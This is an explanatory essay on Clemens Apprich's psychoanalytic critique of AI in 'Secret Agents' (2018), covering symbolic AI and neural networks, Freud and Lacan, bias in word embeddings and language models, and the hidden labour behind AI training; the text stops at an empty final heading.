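# Clemens Apprich's "Secret Agents": a psychoanalytic critique of artificial intelligence and machine learning

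## What is "Secret Agents", and which ideas does it rely on?

*Secret Agents: A Psychoanalytic Critique of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2018) is a sixteen-page article by the media theorist Clemens Apprich about artificial intelligence and the habit of explaining it by comparing it to the brain. Apprich draws on Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who reinterpreted Freud using linguistics, and on Karl Marx's account of how capital comes to look as if it had powers of its own.

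Apprich published the article on 27 July 2018 in "Rethinking AI", an issue of the journal *Digital Culture & Society* (volume 4, issue 1, pages 29–44). The issue's editors, Fuchs and Reichert, wanted a critical look at the hype around brain-inspired computing (*Rethinking AI. Neural Networks, Biometrics and the New Artificial Intelligence*), and the other contributions cover subjects including school software, robot swarms and video games. Apprich had worked at Leuphana University of Lüneburg since 2011 and was a guest professor there in 2017 and 2018, according to the biography in *Errant Intelligence* (2026), the media-art journal MAST's announcement of an interview with him. The University of Applied Arts Vienna made him its professor of media theory and history in 2021, and he has since continued the argument in a book, also titled *Errant Intelligence* (2026).

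Apprich argues that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, still depend on language and rules, because they run on digital code and learn from data that people have already sorted into words and categories. He also argues that human intelligence forms between people, through language and technology, rather than inside a single brain, so a model of the brain alone leaves out most of what needs explaining. Finally, he argues that the apparent autonomy of AI systems hides the people who keep them running, including badly paid workers who label images by hand.

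The "secret agents" of the title are mainly the algorithms. Apprich asks about them what Lacan asked about paranoia: "Who speaks?" He describes artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual task, as a hope of the industry and, towards the end of the article, as a fantasy that serves the industry's interests. He worries about private ownership of the technology, discrimination and hidden labour. He does not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI or whether it might cause a catastrophe.

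### Symbolic AI, neural networks and Google Translate

After a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence under that name in 1956, most researchers tried to build AI by writing down what a mind knows. This approach is symbolic AI, which the philosopher John Haugeland named "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" in 1985. Its programs contain symbols that stand for things and rules, written by people, for getting from some symbols to others. Lewis-Kraus (2016) explains the method with translation in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times report that Apprich cites. To translate English into Japanese, programmers would enter the grammar and the entire dictionary of both languages, and the program would use them to work out a Japanese sentence from the English one. The method works well for chess, where the rules are exact. It works badly for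 ordinary language, because words stray from their dictionary meanings and grammar has about as many exceptions as rules, so a program is liable to turn "minister of agriculture" into "priest of farming".

A neural network consists of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and, in the simplest version, sends a signal if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers supply example inputs with the correct outputs instead of writing a rule for the task, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the correct ones. Apprich describes this as a reversal of classic computing, in which an algorithm turns input into output. In machine learning, the inputs and outputs generate the algorithm. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from many simple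 connected units.

The idea is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed networks of artificial neurons in 1943, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a single-layer network that could learn to sort simple patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", the operation that gives a yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the two weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *t* must be greater than zero, because the total is zero when both inputs are off and the unit must not send a signal. The unit must send a signal when either input is on alone, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*. But then, with both inputs on, the total is at least 2*t*, which is above the threshold, and the unit sends a signal when it should not. Adding a second layer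 solves this problem. Multi-layer networks brought connectionism back in the 1980s, but the data and computing power needed to build very large ones came much later.

In philosophical terms, Apprich calls symbolic AI "creationist" because it rests on the assumption that the world's rules already exist and only need to be formalised. He calls neural networks "evolutionary" because they only approximate, more and more closely, how the world appears. His example is Google Translate, which he says produced clumsy sentences because it used the classical approach, relying on dictionaries and programmed grammar, until Google "secretly" introduced neural networks at the end of 2016.

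The example explains the two kinds of AI well, but it gets the history of Google Translate wrong. Google did begin with rules. According to its *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), the service it opened in 2001 used commercial software, and engineers started work on a replacement in 2003. Och's *Statistical machine translation live* (2006) described a system that learned from billions of words of text, including human translations. By October 2007 this statistical system had replaced the last of the licensed rule-based software, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). So in 2016 neural networks replaced a program that had already been learning from data for a decade. Lewis-Kraus makes this point in the report that Apprich cites.

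In 2016 the program switched to a neural system that takes in a whole sentence at once. The older system cut each sentence into fragments, looked up each fragment in a table of statistically likely translations, and then applied rules to repair word endings and word order. It kept no record of the previous fragment when it translated the next. Le and Schuster (2016) explain in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that one part of the neural network turns the words of the original into lists of numbers, each of which also reflects the words before it. A second part then produces the translation one word at a time, giving most weight at each step to the numbers that matter for the next word.

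In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2016) had people compare the old and neural systems on isolated simple sentences, and found that the neural system made 60 percent fewer errors on average. Lewis-Kraus quotes an example from a Japanese version of a Hemingway story, which the old system translated as "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude" and the new one as "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude". Apprich concludes from such results that the machine can now capture context. This is true within a sentence, but Le and Schuster list neglect of the surrounding paragraph among the system's remaining faults. The change was also not much of a secret. Google announced the neural system for Chinese in September 2016, and when it added more languages in November, users noticed a few days before the press event.

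GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports that Google has been moving its text translation to Gemini since December 2025 and began to roll out a Gemini 4 model for live speech in December 2026. Gemini is a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text for many different tasks.

The mistake about 2016 barely weakens Apprich's thesis. He wants to show that the opposition between symbolic AI and neural networks is false, and a service that combined learned statistics with handwritten repair rules for ten years supports this better than an abrupt switch from one approach to the other would.

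Apprich also criticizes the use of the brain as a model for AI. He writes that the idea behind neural networks is to mimic the structure of the brain in electronic form, but he grants in a footnote that nobody in the field seriously claims to recreate a human brain. Fuchs and Reichert go further in their introduction to the same issue, writing that it no longer matters in the new AI whether its methods match the biology of human intelligence. Apprich's critique therefore applies to the view that understanding is a matter of having enough neurons and enough data. It applies less to engineers who use "neural" only as a label.

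### Freud's psychic apparatus

This picture reminds Apprich of late nineteenth-century psychiatry, which regarded mental illnesses as diseases of the brain. Freud came from that tradition, and in 1895 he drafted an unfinished "psychology for neurologists" that described mental processes as transmissions between neurons. Apprich acknowledges that this is close to an artificial neural network. The difference, he thinks, is that Freud cared much more about how the neurons functioned than about what they were made of, and soon looked beyond the individual's head.

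The psychic apparatus is Freud's name for the mind as a mechanism that takes in impressions, stores them and works on them, mostly without the person's awareness. In his later version it has three parts: the id, the seat of the drives; the ego, which deals with reality; and the super-ego, which holds the commands and prohibitions of parents and society. Much of the apparatus thus comes from outside. For example, a woman whose parents scolded her as a child for interrupting at dinner has forgotten the scoldings forty years later, yet she feels guilty whenever she cuts someone off in a meeting. Her parents' influence has become part of how her mind works and now operates by itself. Apprich says that the apparatus "automates" external influences, the same word he uses for machines.

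Freud also compared the apparatus to the *Wunderblock*, or mystic writing-pad, a child's toy made of a wax tablet under a transparent sheet. Pressing on the sheet with a stylus makes writing appear. Lifting the sheet clears it for new writing, but the grooves stay in the wax. Freud thought that perception likewise stays open to new impressions while memory keeps the old ones out of sight. Apprich holds that such references to technology are more than metaphors and form the theoretical foundation of the unconscious. This is a strong reading, given that Freud himself pointed out that the comparison fails in one respect, because the pad, unlike memory, cannot bring back an erased text on its own.

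### Lacan: signifier, symbolic, imaginary

Lacan started from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's division of every sign into a signifier (the sound or written mark) and a signified (the concept that goes with it). He gave the signifier priority, reversing the common-sense view that people have a thought first and then look for the word. He illustrated this with two identical doors, one labelled "Ladies" and the other "Gentlemen". Only the words determine what each room is and who may enter. On this view, a word gets its meaning from its place among other words, in a chain that never ends at a thing itself, much as a dictionary defines words with more words.

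The symbolic is Lacan's term for the order of language, law and signs, which exists before any person and shapes what that person can think and say. A child enters it before she is born. Her parents have picked a first name, the law supplies a surname and a nationality, and the family already speaks of her as the second daughter. When she learns to say "I", she will take both the word and the rules for using it from other people.

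Lacan and symbolic AI use the word "symbolic" in different senses. In symbolic AI, a symbol is an item in a program that represents something in the world, and a programmer has specified what the program may do with it. In Lacan's sense, people live in the symbolic whether or not anyone has written down its rules. Apprich's argument that networks remain symbolic relies on moving from one sense to the other, which he supports with a line from Lacan: "The symbolic world, that is the world of the machine".

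Lacan also held that the unconscious is "structured like a language". For him it works by operations on signifiers, in which one word replaces another or slides to a neighbouring one, and is not the store of wild instincts that many people imagine. Slips of the tongue are an everyday example. A host who is tired of a neighbour's visits means to say "How nice that you're living so near" but says "leaving" instead of "living". The two words are unrelated in meaning, but they sound alike, and this similarity lets the host's wish slip out.

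The imaginary, by contrast, is the realm of images, especially self-images. Lacan traced it to infants who can barely control their limbs but see a complete, well-defined figure in the mirror and take it to be themselves. Adults do something similar when they put a good photograph on a profile page and feel that the composed, self-sufficient person in it is who they really are. The imaginary makes the self seem whole and independent, which hides how much of it came from elsewhere. Apprich rarely uses the term, but the idea matters to him. He writes that the conscious mind is only an "imaginary inner view" of conditions outside it, and that humans' biggest illusion may be that they created the symbolic order and are its masters.

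### The "psychoanalysis of things"

Apprich extends Freud's and Lacan's work on people to machines through a "psychoanalysis of things", a phrase from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943). This approach starts from a material object and works back to its meaning for human beings. Sartre took the idea from Gaston Bachelard, a French philosopher who had studied the fantasies that people attach to fire, water and other elements. Sartre's main example is slime, which is neither solid nor liquid and clings to the hand that grasps it. He argued that slime disgusts people because they find in it a whole way of being, one in which the thing they possess begins to possess them.

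Apprich borrows the phrase for a similar inquiry into technical objects. He wants to bring out assumptions that people have built into AI and no longer notice, such as the assumption that intelligence belongs to an individual brain. Translation programs can contain such assumptions too. Lewis-Kraus mentions that researchers in statistical translation first relied on millions of pages of bilingual records from the Canadian Parliament. In a program built on those records, the way official translators rendered politicians' speech becomes the standard for translating between English and French. No one had to choose this standard, and a user who types in a love letter has no way of knowing about it.

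Sartre is an odd choice for a project that relies on the unconscious, because he rejected the concept. He thought that the mind has no hidden parts, and that belief in them conflicts with human freedom. Trotter (2019), in *The Fantastic Structure of Freedom*, notes that many philosophers therefore see little common ground between Sartre and psychoanalysis, though he finds some in their accounts of imagination. Apprich does not discuss this conflict. He takes from Sartre only the idea that things can be questioned as well as people, and relies on Freud and Lacan for the theory of what is hidden in them.

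## Why does Apprich say neural networks still depend on symbols, and what is their unconscious?

Apprich argues that explaining intelligence by the brain's structure revives a nineteenth-century habit of reducing the mind to biology, although Freud and Lacan had already placed the mind partly outside the head, in language. Digital computers also work by manipulating signs according to rules. He concludes that symbolic AI and neural networks both belong to the symbolic, and that setting one against the other is "a false opposition". He adds that networks absorb human assumptions and prejudices along with their training data, usually without anyone noticing. These assumptions and prejudices are the main content of what he calls the technological unconscious, the technical and linguistic processes that shape thought and behaviour unnoticed.

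### The critique of biologism

Biologism is the reduction of mental and social life to biology. Apprich objects that a brain scan might show where a feeling of guilt occurs, but the rules the person feels guilty about breaking come from a family and a language. In *Die Maschine auf der Couch* ("The machine on the couch"), a German article that continues the critique, Apprich (2019) adds a political objection. He cites Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, a history of attempts to rank people by skull measurements and IQ tests, and warns against modelling AI on a supposedly natural intelligence. An artificial hip makes sense, he writes, because mammals have natural hips for it to replace. He doubts that artificial intelligence has any comparable natural object to replace.

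Warren McCulloch, the co-inventor of artificial neurons, fits this description. He firmly opposed psychoanalysis and gave a lecture called "Why the Mind Is in the Head". According to Apprich, his mechanical picture of thought came with the hope of intervening directly in the brain's circuits.

Later researchers fit it less well. Frank Rosenblatt called his perceptrons "extreme simplifications of the central nervous system", in a passage that the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli quotes in *Machines that Morph Logic* (2017), an essay in the journal Glass Bead. Apprich concedes that nobody is seriously trying to recreate a brain and maintains only that the brain supplies the model. But researchers can use that model without accepting the old doctrine. The skull measurers thought ability was inborn, whereas a network usually starts with random weights and gets its abilities from examples. In this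 respect connectionism is closer to Freud, who thought the outside world helps form the psychic apparatus, than to the psychiatry he left behind.

### Kittler and the "false opposition"

Apprich connects psychoanalysis to computers through Friedrich Kittler, a German media theorist who interpreted Freud and Lacan as theorists of media technology. Besides the symbolic and the imaginary, Lacan had a third term, the real, for whatever cannot be put into words or images. Kittler equated the real with unlimited chance and argued that digital encoding turns it into a syntax with laws.

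A compact disc is a simple example. The air pressure in a concert hall varies continuously. A digital recorder measures it 44,100 times a second and rounds each measurement to one of 65,536 values. The result is a string of signs that a machine can store and rearrange by rule. Kittler tied consciousness to eyes and ears, and located the unconscious in the encoded signs, which no one sees or hears. Apprich concludes that people, symbolic AI and neural networks are all "subjected to the same media-technological condition", and that even the most intuitive AI remains bound by the rules of digital computers.

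The early history of neural networks supports Apprich better than this argument does. As he explains in the 2019 article, McCulloch and Pitts's neurons either fire or do not, so each can represent a statement that is true or false, and an electronic switch can do the same. A unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, computes "or" if its threshold is 1 and "and" if its threshold is 2.

No single unit of this kind can compute "exclusive or", but a network with a hidden layer, which is a layer of units between input and output, can. One hidden unit computes "or" and the other computes "and". The output unit has a threshold of 1 and gives the "or" unit a weight of 1 and the "and" unit a weight of −1. If exactly one input is on, the total is 1 − 0 = 1, and the output unit fires. If both are on, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, and if both are off, it is 0 − 0 = 0, so the output unit does not fire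 in either case. The network's weights thus express a rule of symbolic logic, "one or the other but not both".

Every weight in a digital network is a string of ones and zeros, and the computer changes it by following explicit rules, but this does not show that everything the network learns is symbolic. A computer can also simulate a hurricane by following explicit rules, and that does not make wind symbolic. The symbols in symbolic AI stand for things such as ministers and farms, whereas the bits in a network stand for numbers such as 0.37, which need not mean anything individually. For example, a network with two hidden units that learns "exclusive or" from examples may end up with weights with which neither unit computes "or", "and" or any other named operation.

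Computer scientists draw the distinction at this level. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast symbolic expressions and inference rules designed by people with representations that a program learns from data. Pasquinelli, in *From algorithmic thinking to thinking machines*, likewise separates algorithms that implement logic directly from those that build a model, although Apprich cites Pasquinelli's earlier work in support. A neural network also doesn't need digital code. Rosenblatt's first perceptron machine stored its weights in potentiometers, adjustable resistors that electric motors turned during training.

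Apprich's later article creates a further difficulty. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby explained paranoia by how a mind organises its processing of symbols, and set aside the comparison between neurons and transistors. Apprich calls this a decisive point, though he criticises Colby on other grounds. If the organisation of the processing matters more than the hardware, we cannot tell whether a network's knowledge is symbolic from the fact that it runs on digital hardware.

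The argument from code therefore fails if "symbolic" means what it does in "symbolic AI". In Lacan's sense, a network belongs to the symbolic if it gets its distinctions from human language, whatever it runs on. Apprich needs the argument about learning to show that networks get their distinctions this way.

### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Alan Turing discussed an objection he traced to Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. She thought such a machine could only carry out its programmer's instructions and never originate anything. Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments.

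Apprich uses this answer to make a different point, that an educated machine depends on its educators. For example, a program that learns from photographs labelled "wolf" and "dog" learns to distinguish the two the way the people who labelled them did. Someone also chose the photographs and decided that these were the categories that mattered.

Stereotypes in ordinary language also influence a network, without anyone deliberately choosing them. Apprich's evidence is an experiment by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words. Most people are faster when "flower" shares a response key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and many show a similar pattern with names typical of different ethnic groups.

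Caliskan and colleagues tested GloVe instead of people. GloVe is a program that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Their version came from a crawl of the web containing 840 billion words and other pieces of text. The researchers scored each flower and insect name by taking its average similarity to 25 pleasant words and subtracting its average similarity to 25 unpleasant ones. They then divided the difference between the average flower and insect scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is an effect size, and by convention 0.8 is large.

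Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Names typical of European Americans were more strongly associated with pleasant words than names typical of African Americans were (1.41), and men's names were closer than women's to words about careers as opposed to family (1.81). The team found every association it looked for, but warned against comparing these figures with those from human tests, because the "subjects" here were words. The associations also reflected facts. The strength of the association between each of 50 occupations and women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women who worked in that occupation in the United States in 2015.

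This is good evidence for Apprich. GloVe has no access to flowers or people, only to which words appear near each other, and it still acquires both knowledge and prejudice. Lacan's view that a word gets its meaning from its place among other words predicts something of this kind. But the experiment also shows that the explanation needs little psychoanalysis, since counting neighbouring words involves no repression or hidden wish. Caliskan and colleagues propose that, before looking for a more complicated cause of human prejudice, researchers should check whether people simply absorb it while learning a language.

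### Stereotypes in large language models

Companies now train their language models to avoid prejudiced answers, so direct questions reveal less about their biases than they once did. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions that did not contain enough information to answer, and in 98 percent of cases it correctly replied that it could not tell. They then asked eight models to choose one of two group labels for each word in a list. GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight positive words in one list and "black" next to all eight negative ones. Across the models, the team found consistent stereotypes on 19 of 21 topics. The stereotypes also affected decisions. For example, when GPT-4 had to assign workshops to a married couple, it tended to give the one on weddings to Julia and the one on management to Ben.

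Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with newer models, both with and without having the model write out intermediate steps before answering. The score runs from −1 to 1. A model that gives every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

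| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. For Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and the score still fell by more than two-thirds. In a second experiment, they tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not produce a corresponding reduction there. This suggests that the models do not simply stop relying on word statistics when they reason, and Apsel and Jones ask what part safety training plays.

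A model that gives fair answers to direct questions and stereotyped answers to indirect ones resembles a person with an unconscious only loosely. Bai and colleagues say they do not mean to treat the models as people. The word test forces a choice between two groups, so it shows which associations a model falls back on, and a model can produce these results without having a hidden belief. Claude's association mostly disappears when it writes a few more lines, which makes it more like a habit than like something repressed, since for Freud repressed material resists coming to light.

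### Statistical bias and prejudice

Apprich leads up to the prejudice in language by discussing overfitting, which happens when a program matches accidental details of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whose 2012 article *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* divides a program's errors into bias and variance. Apprich describes bias as the tendency of a network "once trained with an error" to keep learning the same wrong thing, and variance as the tendency to learn random things "independent of the training set".

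Neither description is right. Domingos defines variance as the tendency to learn random things regardless of the real signal, and those random things come from the training set. A program with high variance gives very different answers depending on which examples it was trained on. Bias, as Domingos defines it, can occur without any error in the training. His example is a program that can only separate categories with a straight boundary, so it keeps failing where the true boundary has another shape. A single-layer perceptron fails at "exclusive or" for this reason, even with perfect data.

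The difference matters because lower statistical bias can go with greater social prejudice. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply to a company, and its managers interview 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Two programs each learn to predict a woman's chance of an interview from three different samples of the company's records.

- The first program ignores sex and predicts 44, 45 and 46 percent. The average is 45, so its bias is 15 points. Its variance, the average squared distance from its own mean, is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.7.
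- The second program looks at women separately, but has few records to go on, and predicts 20, 30 and 40 percent. The average is exactly right, so its bias is 0. Its variance is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 66.7.

The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which comes to about 225.7 for the first program and 66.7 for the second. The first program is biased in the statistical sense even though it treats men and women alike, while the second has no statistical bias because it has learned the managers' prejudice. With more records, the second program's variance would shrink and it would copy the discrimination more closely.

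So overfitting does not explain why networks discriminate. Caliskan and colleagues, whom Apprich cites next, distinguish these meanings. They use "bias" for prior information of any kind, which every intelligent system needs, and "stereotyped" for biases that come from parts of culture known to lead to harm. Pasquinelli makes a mistake similar to Apprich's when he attributes the failure of face recognition on Black people's faces to overfitting. A system trained on white faces may work well on new white faces, and it fails on Black faces because its makers left them out of the training data.

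Apprich's conclusion still holds after this correction, and is arguably stronger. He treats bias and variance as "unconscious effects" of networks, as if their unconscious consisted of malfunctions. The word experiments suggest instead that a network acquires prejudice by learning language well. This is closer to Lacan's idea that people take on the symbolic order by learning to speak.

### Features, data and feedback

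A feature is a property that a program uses to tell examples apart. A spam filter, for example, might use the number of exclamation marks in an email. Apprich writes that people can design features and do so in almost all machine learning. He again relies on Domingos, who says that most of the work goes into designing features. That was a fair description of the field in 2012.

But Apprich also cites LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), whose review article *Deep Learning* gives the opposite account of the networks he discusses. They say the key aspect of deep learning is that the features "are not designed by human engineers". In an image network, the first layer typically learns to detect edges, the second finds arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects and then whole objects. Engineers don't have to specify how a Samoyed, a wolf-like white dog, differs from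 a white wolf.

The best reply on Apprich's behalf is that people still make choices, but at other stages. Even in LeCun and colleagues' account, someone collects the images, labels each one, and chooses the measure of error that training reduces. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in existing text, which removes most of the labelling at that stage, but people wrote much of that text and companies select it. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training. Human influence therefore remains, but it is harder to find, because no one can read all the text behind a language model the way an engineer can read a list of handmade features.

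### Can a network invent new categories?

Apprich borrows a stronger claim from Pasquinelli, who writes that networks work within the human categories in their training data and cannot make the leap to "the invention of radically new categories". Pasquinelli bases this on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished induction, which extends a pattern to new cases, from abduction, which devises a theory to explain the facts. In his view, networks automate induction and at most a weak form of abduction, but not the strong abduction involved in discovering a scientific law or creating a metaphor. Magee points out in *Hypothetical Machines* that if machines can only reproduce well-defined tasks, human activity must remain an irreducible part of any economy.

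The claim holds for a classifier with a fixed list of answers, since a network whose only outputs are "apple" and "pear" can't identify a new fruit. It is much less convincing for systems that produce text of any length. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. The theorem states that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

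No existing text contained a proof, so the proofs rule out the broader reading of Pasquinelli's claim, that a network can only return correlations from its training data. They do not show that a machine can found a new field with its own categories, because people had posed the problem and defined its terms. It is hard to decide whether the ideas in such a proof are "radically" new, because neither Pasquinelli nor Apprich gives a test for this.

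### Could a network develop a psychic apparatus?

Apprich quotes Pasquinelli's verdict that neural networks show no sign of autonomous intelligence or consciousness, but he is more open to the idea of machine minds. He says consciousness may be the wrong thing to ask about. A child develops memory, language and problem-solving through contact with the outside world, and Apprich sees "no good reason why a machine shouldn't". He then asks whether neural networks might develop a psychic apparatus of their own.

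Apprich's example is long short-term memory, a network design from 1997 with memory cells that can hold a value over many steps. Kittler thought computers solved Freud's problem of taking in new impressions while keeping old ones, because they separate working memory from permanent storage. To Apprich, networks with memory cells seem to bring something similar to machine learning.

Memory is only a small part of what Freud described. When a memory cell drops a value according to its learned settings, the value is gone, whereas Freud thought a repressed memory persists and comes back in slips and symptoms. Still, Apprich's theory doesn't rule out that a network could develop a psychic apparatus. If such an apparatus forms when language from outside becomes part of how an individual works, then a machine that learns from language meets at least one of the conditions. Apprich leaves the question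 open and does not say what would count as a sign that a network had developed one.

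## Who are the secret agents, and what does paranoia have to do with them?

"Secret Agents" first uses the word "agent" in connection with Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proof about perceptrons. In *The Society of Mind* (1985), Minsky described the mind as a crowd of "mental agents", simple processes with no intelligence of their own. When a child stacks bricks, for example, one agent finds a brick, another grasps it and a third lets go. Apprich treats these agents as if they were neurons, although grasping a brick takes many neurons. He later cites the textbook definition from computer science, in which an agent perceives its surroundings and acts to maximise its chances of success. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from the stairs is an agent in this sense, even if it contains no neural network.

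Towards the end of the article, Apprich suggests that many of the "intelligent agents" in smart devices are really badly paid workers, and in his last sentence he says that "we all are the secret agents of artificial intelligence". He seems to mean that anyone who writes, uploads or clicks supplies material for it. The pun works because "agent" can mean someone who acts or someone who acts on another's behalf, and a secret agent does both for a hidden employer.

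### Hidden labour

Apprich's main example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that researchers use to train and test image recognition. People had to label every image by hand. If three people each looked at every image for two seconds, they would spend about 23,000 hours in total, or nearly twelve years of full-time work. Much of the labeling was done through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for tasks that computers can't do. Apprich writes that ImageNet, at its peak, was one of the site's biggest employers. Amazon named the site after a chess-playing machine that had a human player hidden inside. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in the eighteenth century to impress the Empress Maria Theresa.

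Facebook's assistant M was closer to Kempelen's trick. According to Apprich, it relied for a long time on employees who pretended to be chatbots. He thinks companies have to hide such work to sustain the illusion of a fully automatic intelligence.

Much of this work is still badly paid. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers remain the underpaid labour behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots. Data workers in the United States describe low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

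AI companies now hire professionals too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains why in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A computer can check whether code runs, but it has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies pay people who know the job to write detailed criteria for doing it well. One of them, a former journalist who goes by the name Katya, had moved into marketing, where AI had already automated much of the work. She found the data company Mercor through an advertisement promising at least $45 an hour. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and lists of what made the answers ideal. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". They paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it.

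Katya's story supports what Apprich says about secrecy, but her problem was insecurity more than low pay. The secrecy also isn't uniform. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and data companies advertise their experts' qualifications, which help to sell training data. Companies have no such reason to publicize moderators' distress, and a sociologist whom Shaikh (2026) interviewed for *Exploited Data Workers Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"* says that AI companies deliberately make workers in the Global South invisible.

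### Fetishism and collective intelligence

Apprich explains the concealment with Marx's idea of fetishism, which means treating a product of human labour as if its powers were its own. For example, €1,000 in a savings account becomes €1,030 after a year and seems to have grown by itself, although the interest ultimately comes from people's work. Marx mocked the idea that capital "brings forth living offspring, or, at the least, lays golden eggs". Apprich sees the same fantasy in the hope for an AI that generates itself.

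The comparison is imperfect because, for Marx, capital keeps growing only as long as people keep working, whereas a trained network keeps its abilities after its labellers stop. It can still tell a Samoyed from a wolf on a laptop with no internet connection, even if everyone who labelled the photographs has retired. The network really does have this ability, and the illusion is that it acquired it without anyone's help.

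Apprich also thinks fetishism hides the collective nature of intelligence. He draws on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, who held that people become individuals psychologically and socially at the same time, and that technology carries the shared experience they need for this. Bernard Stiegler, who built on Simondon, added that a person's psychic apparatus forms by passing through circuits of this shared experience. For example, a girl who multiplies large numbers on paper uses numerals and a layout that other people worked out over centuries, and the page stores the intermediate results for her. In "Die Maschine auf der Couch", Apprich concludes that AI is less artificial than collective. He says it depends on people including miners and cleaners as well as programmers and users.

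This account of where intelligence comes from is hard to dispute. But a surgeon's skill is collective in the same way, and patients still need to know what the surgeon can do without help.

### Is the autonomy of AI only an appearance?

Apprich writes that techno-capitalism and its denied dependence on labour lie behind the "appearance of an absolute autonomy" of AI. This was literally true of Facebook's M, which could not have done much of what users asked without its employees, just as Kempelen's machine could not have played without the man inside. The ImageNet labellers, however, had finished their work before anyone used the networks trained on it.

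The difference matters more for the personal agents of 2026. "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (Fortune, December 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user has connected. Thousands of people like Katya may have helped to train such a system, but they don't choose which emails it sends, and it can act while nobody is watching.

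Apprich's comparison of machines with children allows for this, since he writes that a child progresses "from dependency to increasing autonomy". If he replied, with Lacan, that human autonomy is also partly an illusion, then the illusion wouldn't be peculiar to AI, and pointing it out wouldn't tell a user whether anyone will check a purchase before the money leaves the account.

### "Who speaks?"

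Apprich mentions paranoia only in the abstract and introduction of "Secret Agents", where he takes the question "Who speaks?" from Lacan's seminar on the psychoses. One of Lacan's patients said a neighbour's lover had called her "Sow!" in the corridor. She admitted she had murmured "I've just been to the butcher's" just before hearing the insult. Lacan treated the insult as part of her own speech, which she heard as coming from someone else.

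Apprich wants to ask the same question about algorithms. If a translation program refers to a nurse of unstated sex as "she", the word appears on screen but reflects the habits of countless writers and the choices of a company. The article doesn't develop the comparison with paranoia any further, but Apprich does so in other essays.

Apprich (2018), in *Vom Wahn- und Wahrsprechen des technologisch Unbewussten*, plays on the German words for delusion (*Wahn*) and truth-telling (*Wahrsprechen*). He argues that a delusion can reveal something true, and applies this to technology. In March 2018, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa startled users by laughing for no apparent reason. Apprich thinks this frightened them because it exposed the device's hidden recording. Amazon explained that Alexa had misheard other sounds as a command to laugh, which was less mysterious but also reminded people that the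 device was listening.

In the same essay he also asks, "Who is responsible?" He wants to know whether someone can sue an algorithm that discriminates, and where people can turn if a program wrongly identifies them as a security threat. He objects to people handing machines political decisions that they ought to make together. He doesn't blame the technological unconscious as such, because human culture has always had unconscious prejudices. For unsupervised agents, this question is more useful than "Who speaks?", since a court can assign responsibility for a purchase without deciding whose voice was behind it.

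### The paranoid machine

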